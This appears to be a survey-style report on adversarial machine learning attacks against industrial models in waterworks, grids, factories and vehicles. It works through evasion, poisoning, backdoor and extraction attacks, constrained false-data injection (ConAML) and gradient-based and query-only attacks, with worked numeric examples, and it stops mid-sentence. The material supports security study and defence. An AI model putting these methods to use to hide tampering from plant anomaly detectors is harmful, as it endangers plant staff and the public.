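# Adversarial machine learning in industry: attack tools and where they have been tested

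## What does adversarial machine learning attack in an industrial system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of ways to resist them. It is a branch of computer security. The attacks exploit the way a model generalises from a limited stock of examples, so they can succeed even when the program has none of the mistakes an ordinary intruder looks for, such as a login page that accepts any password. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the earliest work to 1988 and the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. The literature has grown fast since then, and Vassilev and colleagues put the number of papers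 between 2021 and July 2024 at more than 11,000.

Similar models now run in factories, waterworks, power grids and vehicles, where a wrong output can have physical effects, such as moving a valve.

### A trained model and the attacks on it

A trained model is a function that turns an input x into an output y = f(x). Engineers choose a general form for f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs match a set of known examples as closely as possible. Then they deploy the model, which means they use it on new inputs, usually with the parameters fixed.

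For a pump with a vibration sensor, a model's input might be one second of readings, and its output a label, "healthy" or "worn bearing" (classification), or a number, such as the hours left before failure (regression). An anomaly detector needs no labelled faults. Engineers typically train it on normal operation only, so that it learns to predict what each sensor should read. In use, it raises an alarm when the gap |x − x̂| between the actual reading x and the prediction x̂ exceeds a threshold.

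An evasion attack changes the input x but not the model f. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, often a very small one, so that f(x + δ) is wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an intruder in a waterworks might shift a few flow and level readings just enough that an anomaly detector raises no alarm while a tank overfills.

Poisoning changes f itself by corrupting its training. The attacker inserts false samples into the training data, alters genuine ones or swaps their labels. Someone with access to a plant's records could relabel a few months of worn-bearing recordings as healthy, and the next fault-diagnosis model would learn to classify worn bearings as healthy. In model poisoning, a more direct form, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. This matters most in federated learning, where several sites train a shared model by sending in updates,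 because one dishonest site can send a harmful update.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker usually plants a pattern in the training data and later includes it in an input to the finished model, which behaves normally when the pattern is absent. For example, an inspection camera with a backdoor might reliably reject cracked castings except those with a particular printed mark.

In model theft, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, an attacker copies a model that belongs to someone else. A competitor could send thousands of vibration recordings to a machine builder's online diagnosis service and train a copy on the diagnoses it returns. An attacker could also use the copy as a surrogate model to prepare evasion attacks against the original.

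Privacy attacks target a model's training data. An outsider who can query an electricity-demand model might work out from its forecasts when a certain factory runs its night shift. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, warn in joint guidance that pressures, temperatures and flow rates that a plant would otherwise soon discard can persist in statistical form in a model trained on them.

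Power engineers use an older term that overlaps with these, false data injection, for attacks that alter live measurements. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies of networked industrial equipment, distinguishes false data injection from poisoning because it happens while the system runs. According to the review, the attack also becomes poisoning if someone later retrains the model on the altered measurements. It is hard to know how often this happens, but plants do retrain their models on data from the same sensors.

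### One reading, from the tank to the model

Industrial plants keep their operational technology (OT), the computers that run equipment, partly separate from the office network. Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue Model, which has levels numbered 0 to 5. A single measurement passes through most of these levels.

Suppose a sensor above a water tank measures a depth of 1.8 metres. The sensor is at level 0, with the valves and pumps. Its signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at level 1, a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and drives the equipment many times a second. If the program's limit is 1.75 metres, the PLC closes the inlet valve. At level 2, a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, collects the reading from the PLC and displays it on an operator's screen. At level 3, a historian, the plant's data archive, stores it with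 a time stamp, perhaps for years. Copies may then go up to the business network at levels 4 and 5.

Models can run at almost any of these points. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection. Models at level 2 check SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models at level 3 use data from the historian to predict maintenance needs. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used on the business network, sometimes with data exported from lower levels.

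The place of the model matters because the reading can change on the way to it. If an attacker falsifies the depth at the sensor, the PLC acts on the false value and so does everything above it. If the attacker falsifies it between the SCADA system and the historian, the PLC goes on controlling the real tank correctly and only the model gets the wrong number. An experimenter who edits a column of stored readings and reports that the model failed has not yet said which of these happened, and they are very different events for the people standing next to the tank. The historian is an especially awkward spot, as it often supplies both the model's daily inputs and its next training set. A change there can work as evasion today and as poisoning after the next retraining. (Which points an attacker can plausibly reach is a separate question.)

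### What industry uses models for

Vassilev and colleagues judge that predictive models, which classify or forecast, still dominate industrial applications, even though generative systems get most of the attention. One of their main uses is detecting anomalies in sensor readings and in network traffic, where the model is an intrusion detector. Other models diagnose faults from vibration or hydraulic signals, and image classifiers inspect products on the line using cameras. Chip makers' wafer maps, which show where the defects lie on a disc of silicon, have become a standard test set for research.

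Electricity companies use models to forecast demand and to estimate the state of the grid from incomplete measurements. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* also mentions models that detect electricity theft. Vehicles use models to recognise lanes, signs and other road users. Some researchers also use them to detect intrusions on the car's internal network, and *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* points out that attackers can target these detectors too.

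Machine learning models less often control equipment directly. Alsaidlani and colleagues find studies of controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and then set pumps or motors themselves, but conventional programs still control most pumps and motors.

It is hard to tell from the headline figures how much of industry uses these systems. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*). The most common uses were analysing written language (11.8% of firms) and generating pictures, video or sound (9.5%), neither of which involves running a plant. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, a commercial summary of the same survey, gives 13.5% for 2024 and notes that the survey counts any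 use of AI, so the total overstates use in core production.

The better figure for the factory floor is a year older. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* reports that 26.2% of EU manufacturers that used AI in 2024 used it in production processes, slightly fewer than the 27.1% that used it in marketing and sales. If manufacturers took up AI at about the all-sector rate that year, roughly 3.5% of all manufacturers had it in production. This rough estimate probably errs in both directions. It counts firms rather than plants, so a company with one trial project counts as much as one with fifty automated lines. It may also miss models that arrive inside purchased equipment, which CISA and ASD's ACSC say is a growing practice among OT vendors. Still, it seems safe to say that most European manufacturers had no learned model in production to attack in 2024.

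### Advice and control

A wrong output can cause anything from a nuisance to an accident, depending on where the model is used. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a hypothetical example of a model that predicts failures in an industrial generator. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. The model can only read plant data, and a maintenance planner has days or weeks to notice that its recommendation makes no sense.

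When a model sets the speed of a pump, its error directly affects the process and changes the next reading, which becomes the model's next input. The agencies warn that in such systems a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it, and they advise against much active control without a human in the loop. This feedback also makes attacks harder to study. Alsaidlani and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an attack on a controller from a single altered input, because the result depends on how the process responds over time, which may amplify the error or damp it out.

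Attacks on advisory models can also cause harm. An anomaly detector doesn't control any equipment, but an intruder who has already taken control of the valves by ordinary hacking may need to keep it from raising an alarm. Operators also come to rely on such tools, and may miss a danger that the model misses. The risk seems to depend most on whether there is an independent safeguard between the model's output and the equipment, such as a mechanical relief valve, a second sensor that the model does not use, or a person with enough time to check. A planner reading a maintenance report has that time, but a driver whose car misreads a sign at motorway speed may have only a second or two.

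### Five levels of evidence

Published attacks often have very high success rates, but those rates mean little unless we know what the attacks were run against. This report therefore grades every test on five levels of evidence, from a stored file up to a working plant.

At the level of *recorded data*, researchers alter stored readings, images or network traffic and run a model on the result. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can show that a model gives wrong outputs for inputs very close to normal ones. They cannot show whether anyone could get the altered values into a plant or how the plant would respond, because recorded data does not react to the changes. Some datasets are closer to industrial conditions than others. SWaT and WADI, two of the most used, come from small working water plants built for research, whereas NSL-KDD, also popular, holds general network traffic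 with no industrial process behind it. But a study that edits the SWaT files is still a study on recorded data, with the same limits. Recordings also lack an attacker who can adapt to the detector. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* notes that, for cars, high accuracy on an unmodified dataset does not show that a detector can withstand such an attacker.

A *simulation* also computes how the process responds to each command, so a false reading can lead to a wrong valve setting and then to rising pressure. The usual example is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. If the equations are right, a simulation can show whether an attack would push the process into a dangerous state, and how quickly. It includes sensor noise, sticky valves and network delays only if someone has modeled them.

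On a *testbed* the attack has to work through real hardware, with its real timing and protocols. Many testbeds are only partly physical, so it matters which part a result comes from. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe one test in which a real Siemens PLC controlled four simulated water tanks. The attacks caused surges in the water level and shut down the PLC. The shutdown counts as testbed evidence, but the surges should be graded lower because the water was simulated. Even a fully physical testbed is small, and it seldom has the independent safety equipment or experienced shift staff of a large plant.

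Attacks on a *commercial product* address the concern that researchers have been attacking weak models they built themselves. Such a product includes the vendor's filtering and defences, which the vendor rarely explains. Vassilev and colleagues list several products that researchers have evaded, including a malware detector and an email filter, but note that these demonstrations did not result in attacks in the wild. A laboratory test also does not show how the product behaves once an engineer has configured it for a particular site.

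*Live operation* means an installation doing its normal work, whether the attack is an authorised test or a crime. Only here do the model, the equipment, the safety systems and the staff all take part. Evidence from live operation is scarce and usually covers one site without counting failed attempts, so a success rate cannot be computed. It can still correct assumptions made in laboratory research. In a case from office security that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently and found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by computing perturbations.

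The levels grade only the setting of a test, so a high level does not mean that the assumed attacker is realistic. A testbed study may give the attacker complete knowledge of the model, while a study on recorded data may give almost none. The studies are also unevenly spread across the levels. Alsaidlani and colleagues report that only a small number of the 50 studies they reviewed ran tests in a real industrial environment, and that only one gave a concrete measurement of physical timing.

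### The Pelekis review and the choice of sectors

*Adversarial machine learning* (Pelekis, Koutroubas and colleagues, Artificial Intelligence Review, August 2025) is the broadest recent survey of the subject by sector. It covers both privacy and robustness (whether a model keeps giving right outputs under attack). It classifies attacks and defences, reviews robustness benchmarks and open-source tools, and then examines four fields: cars, digital healthcare, electrical power and energy systems, and applications built on large language models.

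That selection follows where AI is in use, which is reasonable for a survey of AI security in general, but it suits industrial equipment poorly. It includes healthcare records and chatbots, which raise serious problems that mostly do not involve a false reading moving a machine, and it leaves out water treatment, process plants and manufacturing. The scope here is therefore limited to sectors that run physical machinery: water and process plants, manufacturing, energy and transport.

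## What must an attacker know, reach and respect?

Whether an attack is possible depends on who is attacking. A competitor who can send recordings to an online diagnosis service may need a different attack from an intruder already inside a waterworks. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes the attacker's knowledge, capability and goal. Capability means what the attacker can alter and sometimes what they can observe.

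*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to the best-studied attacks. In white-box evasion, the attacker must know the model's parameters and be able to alter an input to the finished model. Poisoning requires access to the training data but not to the model's live inputs.

Attack goals fall into the usual computer security categories of availability, integrity and confidentiality. An attack on availability makes the model so inaccurate that nobody can use it. An attack on integrity causes particular wrong outputs but leaves the model working in general. Model theft and privacy attacks breach confidentiality. With an anomaly detector, different attackers may need opposite errors. An intruder who wants to hide a tampered valve needs the detector to miss the tampering, while one who wants operators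 to switch the detector off needs it to raise false alarms. A high success rate at causing one of these errors is little evidence that an attack can cause the other.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks that assume partial knowledge of the target, between white-box and black-box, are usually called grey-box. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on data arranged in rows and columns, and gives the example of an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker can either query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs, or compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target.

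White-box attacks on industrial systems seem unlikely, at least from outsiders. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out of its survey for this reason. Querying the model is also unlikely to work when it is a waterworks' own detector, because the operator has no reason to give strangers access. The remaining option is a transfer attack, which requires the attacker to guess a good deal about the target.

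Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, list three things a black-box attacker has to guess: where the victim's training data came from, which architecture the victim chose, and how many examples of each class the data contained. Each guess can be right or wrong, which makes eight cases. In some 13,000 tests, all on images such as pictures of bicycles and motorbikes, wrong guesses noticeably weakened the attacks. Guessing correctly is probably harder when the target is a plant, because few people have a year of readings from a particular set of tanks, whereas anyone can collect pictures of motorbikes.

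An industrial attacker also needs to know the process. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sulphuric acid tank, where a false level reading must stay below the maximum the sensor can report. An attacker who disguises network traffic must know which properties to leave unchanged, such as the protocol, because changing them would stop the attack itself from working.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, grades attackers by this kind of knowledge. The least informed knows only each sensor's normal range. A better-informed attacker also understands the physics and how the readings depend on one another. A bolder attacker has the same understanding but is willing to push readings to the edge of the permitted range. A fourth grade, with no limits, serves as a comparison. A simple limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted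 range, can catch only a bold or careless attacker. Blakely presents the grading as a modelling assumption, and none of these attackers tunes the false readings against a particular detector, as a stronger attacker would.

### Ways to reach the model

**The physical scene.** An attacker can change what a camera records without breaking into a computer. The usual example is putting stickers on a stop sign, which can make a vision model classify it as a speed limit sign. Anyone who can put up a sticker could also steal the sign, but drivers would notice that sooner. The attack makes less sense in a factory, where a worker who can mark a cracked casting to fool the inspection camera may also be able to carry it past the camera. An outside supplier has more reason to use the attack, since it controls only the castings and the customer inspects them.

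To tamper with **the sensor**, an attacker must get at the device itself, physically or through its software. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *ConAML* that sensors scattered over a large area are hard to guard, but that an attacker can reasonably be assumed to control only some of them. That may be enough, since *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work by Zizzo and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a subset of the variables could manipulate a detector. If the PLC uses the same sensor, though, a false level reading can make the tank overflow without any attack on a model. The attacker would then need to attack a model only to keep an anomaly detector from raising an alarm.

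**The network.** To rewrite readings as they pass between machines, an attacker needs a foothold on the network that carries them. Wang and colleagues note that links between office and plant networks, and old devices with weak security, make such footholds easier to get. An intruder who can rewrite a PLC's messages may well be able to send commands too, and would then need the model attack only as cover. But for an intruder who has reached only the link to the historian, attacking the model may be the most damaging option.

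**The stored training data.** *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) says an attacker can get at training data in local storage or on the link between the collection point and the central server. The attacker needs permission to write to the archive or a way to alter the data in transit. The training program normally only needs to read the data, so a plant can easily deny it write access. Access to an archive doesn't by itself give control of any equipment, so poisoning can let an intruder do something they otherwise couldn't. Poisoning is slow, though, because nothing happens until someone retrains the model. Researchers have studied this route less than its usefulness would suggest. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, most work on industrial control concerns evasion.

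The last route is through the supplier of the model or the software around it. The attacker must first compromise the supplier or persuade the plant's engineers to download something harmful. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a press report of about 100 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that could run malicious code. An attacker who can run code on a plant computer has little need for a subtle backdoor in the model, except perhaps one that survives after the plant cleans the computer. A backdoor is more useful when the plant checks the software but accepts the model's parameters as harmless numbers.

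### Readings that must agree

An attacker who can alter a plant reading still cannot set it to any value they like, because readings from the same equipment depend on one another, unlike the pixels in a photograph, which can each change independently. Li and colleagues give the example of three current meters around a junction, where the current flowing in must equal the sum of the two currents flowing out. If an attacker raises one reading, at least one of the others must change too, or an ordinary error check will reject the data before it reaches any model.

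Other rules are inequalities. Li and colleagues found that one of the seven flow meters in the SWaT water-treatment recordings never reads more than another meter upstream of it, and they confirmed this with the testbed's managers. Two other meters must agree to within a small tolerance for noise.

Some rules also link readings over time. In a tank with a base of 10 square metres, a net inflow of 2 cubic metres an hour must raise the level by 0.2 metres an hour. An attacker who freezes the level reading but leaves the flow readings alone breaks this rule, even though each reading looks normal on its own.

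Checking only that each reading stays within its normal range is a weak test of realism. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacks a model of a nuclear cooling system by changing at most 10 of its 102 inputs, each by no more than one standard deviation. It treats the altered inputs as physically realisable because they stay within operating ranges. But ten readings can each be in range and still contradict the other 92. Blakely, who also works with ranges, says that staying inside them does not show that the plant could produce such readings.

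The same weakness is common in the wider literature. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 took some account of whether the altered data were possible. While 38 enforced valid ranges and types, only 28 enforced relations between features (the columns of the data).

Physical rules restrict the attacker but are not a complete defence. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports an audit by Cho and colleagues in which rules learned from plant records flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 physical attacks in the SWaT record. Rules can cover only what the plant measures, so they miss attacks on a stage without meters. They also miss changes small enough to pass for normal noise.

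### The constrained problem

These restrictions can be written as an optimisation problem. Let x be the true readings, y the correct output, f the model, and L a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that

- maximises L(f(x + δ), y)
- is small: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- touches only reachable sensors: δᵢ = 0 for every sensor i outside the attacker's control
- satisfies the process rules: g(x + δ) ≤ b

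The function g collects the rules, and an equality counts as two inequalities.

Suppose two flow meters sit in series on a pipe, with no branch between them, and both read 2.50. The attacker can change each reading by at most 0.05. The gradient of the model's error with respect to the two readings is (3, −1), so the error grows as the first reading rises and shrinks as the second rises. Without the process rule, the attacker's best step is to raise the first reading to 2.55 and lower the second to 2.45, which increases the error by approximately 3 × 0.05 + (−1) × (−0.05) = 0.20. But the same water passes through both meters, so a difference of 0.10 between them reveals the tampering.

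If the attacker keeps the meters equal, the best step is to raise both to 2.55. The gain is then 3 × 0.05 + (−1) × 0.05 = 0.10, half of what it would be without the rule. How much the rule reduces the gain depends on the gradient. With a gradient of (3, 3) the attacker would lose nothing, because an attacker without the rule would also raise both meters, and with (3, −3) there would be no gain.

### ConAML

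ConAML, short for constrained adversarial machine learning, is a set of procedures for this problem. It assumes an attacker who has no access to the defender's model or training data but can train a surrogate on similar data, perhaps from public records. The attacker controls some of the sensors and knows the linear rules that connect them, but can neither read nor change the rest. The attack must also be ready before the next reading arrives.

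Linear equality rules take the form Φx = c, where x now stands for the readings the attacker controls. The true readings satisfy these rules, so adding a perturbation δ keeps them satisfied exactly when Φδ = 0. The sum of two permitted perturbations is therefore also permitted, and the attacker can build a large change from small steps without checking the total again.

At each step, the procedure divides the reachable readings into independent ones and those that the rules determine from the independent ones. It keeps the gradient for the independent readings, calculates the others from the rules, and scales the result to the chosen step size. If the first flow meter in the example is the independent one, this gives (3, 3), which scales to the correct answer, (0.05, 0.05).

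The shortcut can fail, though. If the second meter is the independent one, the same calculation gives (−1, −1), both readings fall to 2.45, and the model's error shrinks by 0.10. A sounder method would add the gradients along the permitted direction, 3 + (−1) = 2, and so raise both readings. Li and colleagues accurately call their method a best-effort search.

For inequalities, the procedure first takes an unrestricted step and checks whether it breaks any rules. If it does, the procedure goes back and treats the broken rules as equalities on the next attempt. For sensors the attacker cannot read, it fills in many plausible values from the attacker's own data and looks for a single perturbation that works for most of those values.

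Unlike the general problem, ConAML sets no limit on the total size of δ. In the grid experiment, the attacker wants to feed the operator as much false data as possible (false data injection), so a tiny change would be useless even if nobody detected it. The attacker adds the extra perturbation to hide the false data.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated measurements from a standard 39-bus model grid and on SWaT recordings. The defenders' models had been 98.3% and 97.2% accurate before the attacks. The table gives the share of false readings that the models still detected.

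| Attacker's knowledge | Grid: 10, 13 and 15 meters altered | SWaT: 2, 5 and 7 meters altered |
|---|---|---|
| Model and all readings | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Model, but only the altered sensors' readings | 0%, 5.4%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.3% |
| All readings, but not the model | 21.1%, 48.9%, 30.0% | 0%, 53.2%, 89.3% |
| Neither the model nor the other readings | 14.4%, 4.3%, 28.1% | 1.3%, 2.3%, 1.1% |

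The black-box attacks in the bottom row took less than half a second on average, while a traditional grid control system collects readings every two to four seconds. Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker, apparently because each extra sensor added rules to follow.

Surprisingly, among the attackers in the table who did not know the model, those who could read every sensor mostly did worse than those who could not, and the difference is very large with seven SWaT meters. This is probably because the better-informed attacker stops as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong output, and an example that barely causes an error in the surrogate often fails on the real target. An attacker who cannot read every sensor has to search for one perturbation that works with many possible readings, and this search goes beyond that point, so the result transfers better. If so, the better-informed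 attackers were limited by their method rather than by the plant.

The SWaT result is also weaker than it looks, because the false readings the model had learned to detect were normal readings with random noise added. The experiment therefore does not show that ConAML could hide one of the real attacks in the SWaT record, let alone an overflowing tank. Both experiments only scored a classifier on prepared sets of readings, which puts them at or near the level of recorded data.

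In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) present a successor that also handles non-linear rules, by adding a growing penalty to the attacker's objective whenever a perturbation breaks one. They looked for a single fixed perturbation to add to any SWaT reading, and counted an attempt as successful only if it fooled the model and obeyed the rules. Their method succeeded in 49.6% of cases, ConAML in 10.7%, and a standard attack that ignores the rules in none. On WADI, the water-distribution recordings, the figures were 12.2%, 1.1% and 0%.

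The zeros are good evidence that attacks borrowed from image research can fail completely when they must obey the rules. The comparison with ConAML needs more care. It gave the attackers full knowledge of the model, and its rules for the two water systems were linear relations learned from the data. It also started from normal readings, so a success was a false alarm, and the comparison doesn't measure how often either method could conceal an intrusion.

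### The survey of 271 practitioners

In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Grosse and colleagues asked how often companies give attackers the access that research papers assume. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Between April and July 2023, they used social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts to recruit people who worked directly with AI models or data. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question, and about half had models in production.

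| What outsiders can do | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Reach the model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submit inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Obtain the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

In the most common arrangement, 32.8% of participants let outsiders submit inputs and receive outputs but nothing more. Another 25.1% allowed no access, and the rest gave other answers or none. Only 4.1% gave outsiders everything they would need for white-box evasion, which includes knowledge of the model. The share rises to 34.6% if that knowledge is not required.

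The survey mainly concludes that all six attacks it considered are possible somewhere, but that research often assumes the attacker has too much access. Of the 16 poisoning papers it drew on, 13 tested attacks that altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the rest tested attacks that altered more. At most about a tenth of participants took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. The attacks in most of the black-box evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants reported a query limit in that range.

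That last mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a company that allows unlimited queries also allows 500, and nearly 29% of participants allowed at least 100. The case against the white-box assumption is much stronger. The supplier route also looks more open than the others, as 48.1% of participants adapted third-party models and 88.8% used open-source code.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and companies' practices may well have changed since. Dyrmishi and colleagues later reviewed 53 research studies and found that only 15 tested whether an attack transfers to another model, which an attacker without access would need to know.

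The figures are hard to apply to a waterworks or a chemical plant. About 9% of participants worked in or for the car industry, but many others were in healthcare, finance or cybersecurity. More importantly, the questions concerned access through channels the practitioners knew about, whereas most attackers of a plant would have to break in. A detector on a closed control network would probably count as allowing no access until someone broke into the network.

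## How do the attacks work?

Nearly every evasion attack is a way of solving the attacker's problem set out above. The attacks differ in how much the attacker can learn about f and in what counts as a small change. Most come from image research and don't include process rules, although an attacker can often add them.

### A fault detector fooled by hand

Take a linear fault detector with three readings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes

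score = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5

and reports a fault when the score is above zero. A worn machine gives the readings (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), so the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the detector correctly reports a fault.

An attacker can tell from the signs of the weights which way to change each reading. Lowering the first and third readings reduces the score, and so does raising the second. If the attacker changes each reading by 0.12 in the direction that reduces the score, the readings become (0.38, 0.32, −0.02). The score is then 0.76 − 0.32 − 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.08, which means healthy.

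A step of size ε lowers the score by ε × (2 + 1 + 1) = 4ε. The label changes once 4ε exceeds 0.4, so any step above 0.10 is enough. A sensor scaled from 0 to 1 cannot report −0.02, but if the attacker stops the third reading at 0, the score is −0.06 and the machine still passes as healthy. The threshold stays at 0.10 because the third reading reaches 0 at that step.

Moving every reading equally is only one way to keep a perturbation small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures of size, and each leads to a different attack on the detector. The changes below bring the detector's score exactly to zero, so the attacker has to make slightly larger ones.

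| What the attacker keeps small | Changes to the three readings | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | −0.10, +0.10, −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | −0.133, +0.067, −0.067 | 0.163 |
| Number of readings changed (L0) | −0.20, 0, 0 | 1 |

An intruder who controls only the first sensor has to use the last row.

### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the gradient gives the direction, rather than a single set of weights. The gradient is a list of slopes showing how quickly the error L grows as each input rises. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate it with backpropagation, the same method engineers use in training.

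Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The method moves every input up or down by ε, depending on the sign of the error's slope with respect to that input. Among all changes of at most ε per input, this one maximises a straight-line approximation of the error. The approximation is exact for a linear model, so the earlier calculation by hand was an example of this attack.

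The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, a step of ε can shift the score by εmn. The fault detector has three inputs with an average weight of 4/3. If it had 300 inputs with the same average weight, a step just over 0.001 would cancel a score of 0.4. This is a reason to expect tiny perturbations to have less effect on a model with a dozen sensors than on one with a quarter of a million pixel values.

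Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models. The method works whether or not this explanation is right, and later evidence for it is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary input and its altered version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner found that the network's raw score for the wrong class changes almost linearly between an input and their own adversarial examples, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the score can rise steadily along a path that crosses many small pieces.

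**Projected gradient descent** replaces the single step, which can overshoot on a curved surface, with many short ones:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

Here α is the length of one short step. The projection Π returns any input that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. The bound is therefore the same as before, but the search within it is better. The extra steps do not improve the attack on the linear detector, because its slopes never change.

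In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that this attack should be the benchmark. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final errors were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The conjecture is unproven, extrapolates from small image models, and doesn't cover attackers who must also obey process rules.

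**Carlini and Wagner's attack** turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a limit and maximising the error, it looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong class t of the attacker's choice:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(Zₒ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ)

Z stands for the network's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and Zₒ is the highest score among the classes other than t. The second term falls as t's score rises relative to Zₒ, and stops falling once t's score exceeds Zₒ by κ. Setting κ to zero gives the smallest change, while a larger κ raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer and makes the attack more likely to transfer. The constant c balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner chose it with 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps, so the attack is far slower than a single signed step.

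The attack's perturbations can be so small that they stop working when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, and the attacker has to repair them one pixel at a time. A data historian that stores sensor readings to two decimal places would probably cause a similar problem.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks became important because they defeated defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image tested. A defence that stops one attack may therefore fail against a stronger one.

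**The saliency-map attack (JSMA)** limits the number of inputs that change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, give each input i a rating

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summed over all classes j other than t

where F is the network's output for each class. The rating counts only if raising the input makes the target class t more likely and the other classes, taken together, less likely. Otherwise it is zero. The attacker changes the input with the highest rating by a fixed amount, recalculates, and continues until the class changes or the number of altered inputs reaches a cap. In practice Papernot and colleagues picked pixels in pairs, because few single pixels met both conditions.

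On handwritten digits, the attacks reached the chosen class 97.1% of the time and altered 4% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. But the change to each pixel can be large, and in the first demonstration the attack set each chosen pixel directly to full intensity. The equivalent in a plant is a pressure reading that jumps to the top of its range, which a simple limit alarm would catch. An attacker there would need to make smaller changes, and probably alter more sensors.

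### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it may receive a full set of scores or only the final label. With scores, it is possible to estimate the gradient by trial. *ZOO* (2017) nudges one input at a time up and down by a small amount h:

slope for input i ≈ [L(x + h in input i) − L(x − h in input i)] / 2h

Suppose someone queries the fault detector twice, with the first reading set to 0.51 and then to 0.49. The scores are 0.42 and 0.38, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, which is the correct weight.

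Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per input value. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* avoids most of these queries by updating a few pixels at a time and trying the important ones first. For a detector with 50 sensors, a full gradient takes only 100 queries. Query counts from image models therefore exaggerate the difficulty of attacking sensor models, where the main obstacle is getting query access at all.

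Decision-based attacks need only the label that the model outputs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. At each step, the attack tries a random sideways move followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model is still wrong. On one standard image network, its typical perturbation was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack at default settings (a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per value, against 2.2 × 10⁻⁷). The attack needs a very large number of queries.

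Much of that effort goes on rejected moves, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the rejections to use. Their method repeats three steps:

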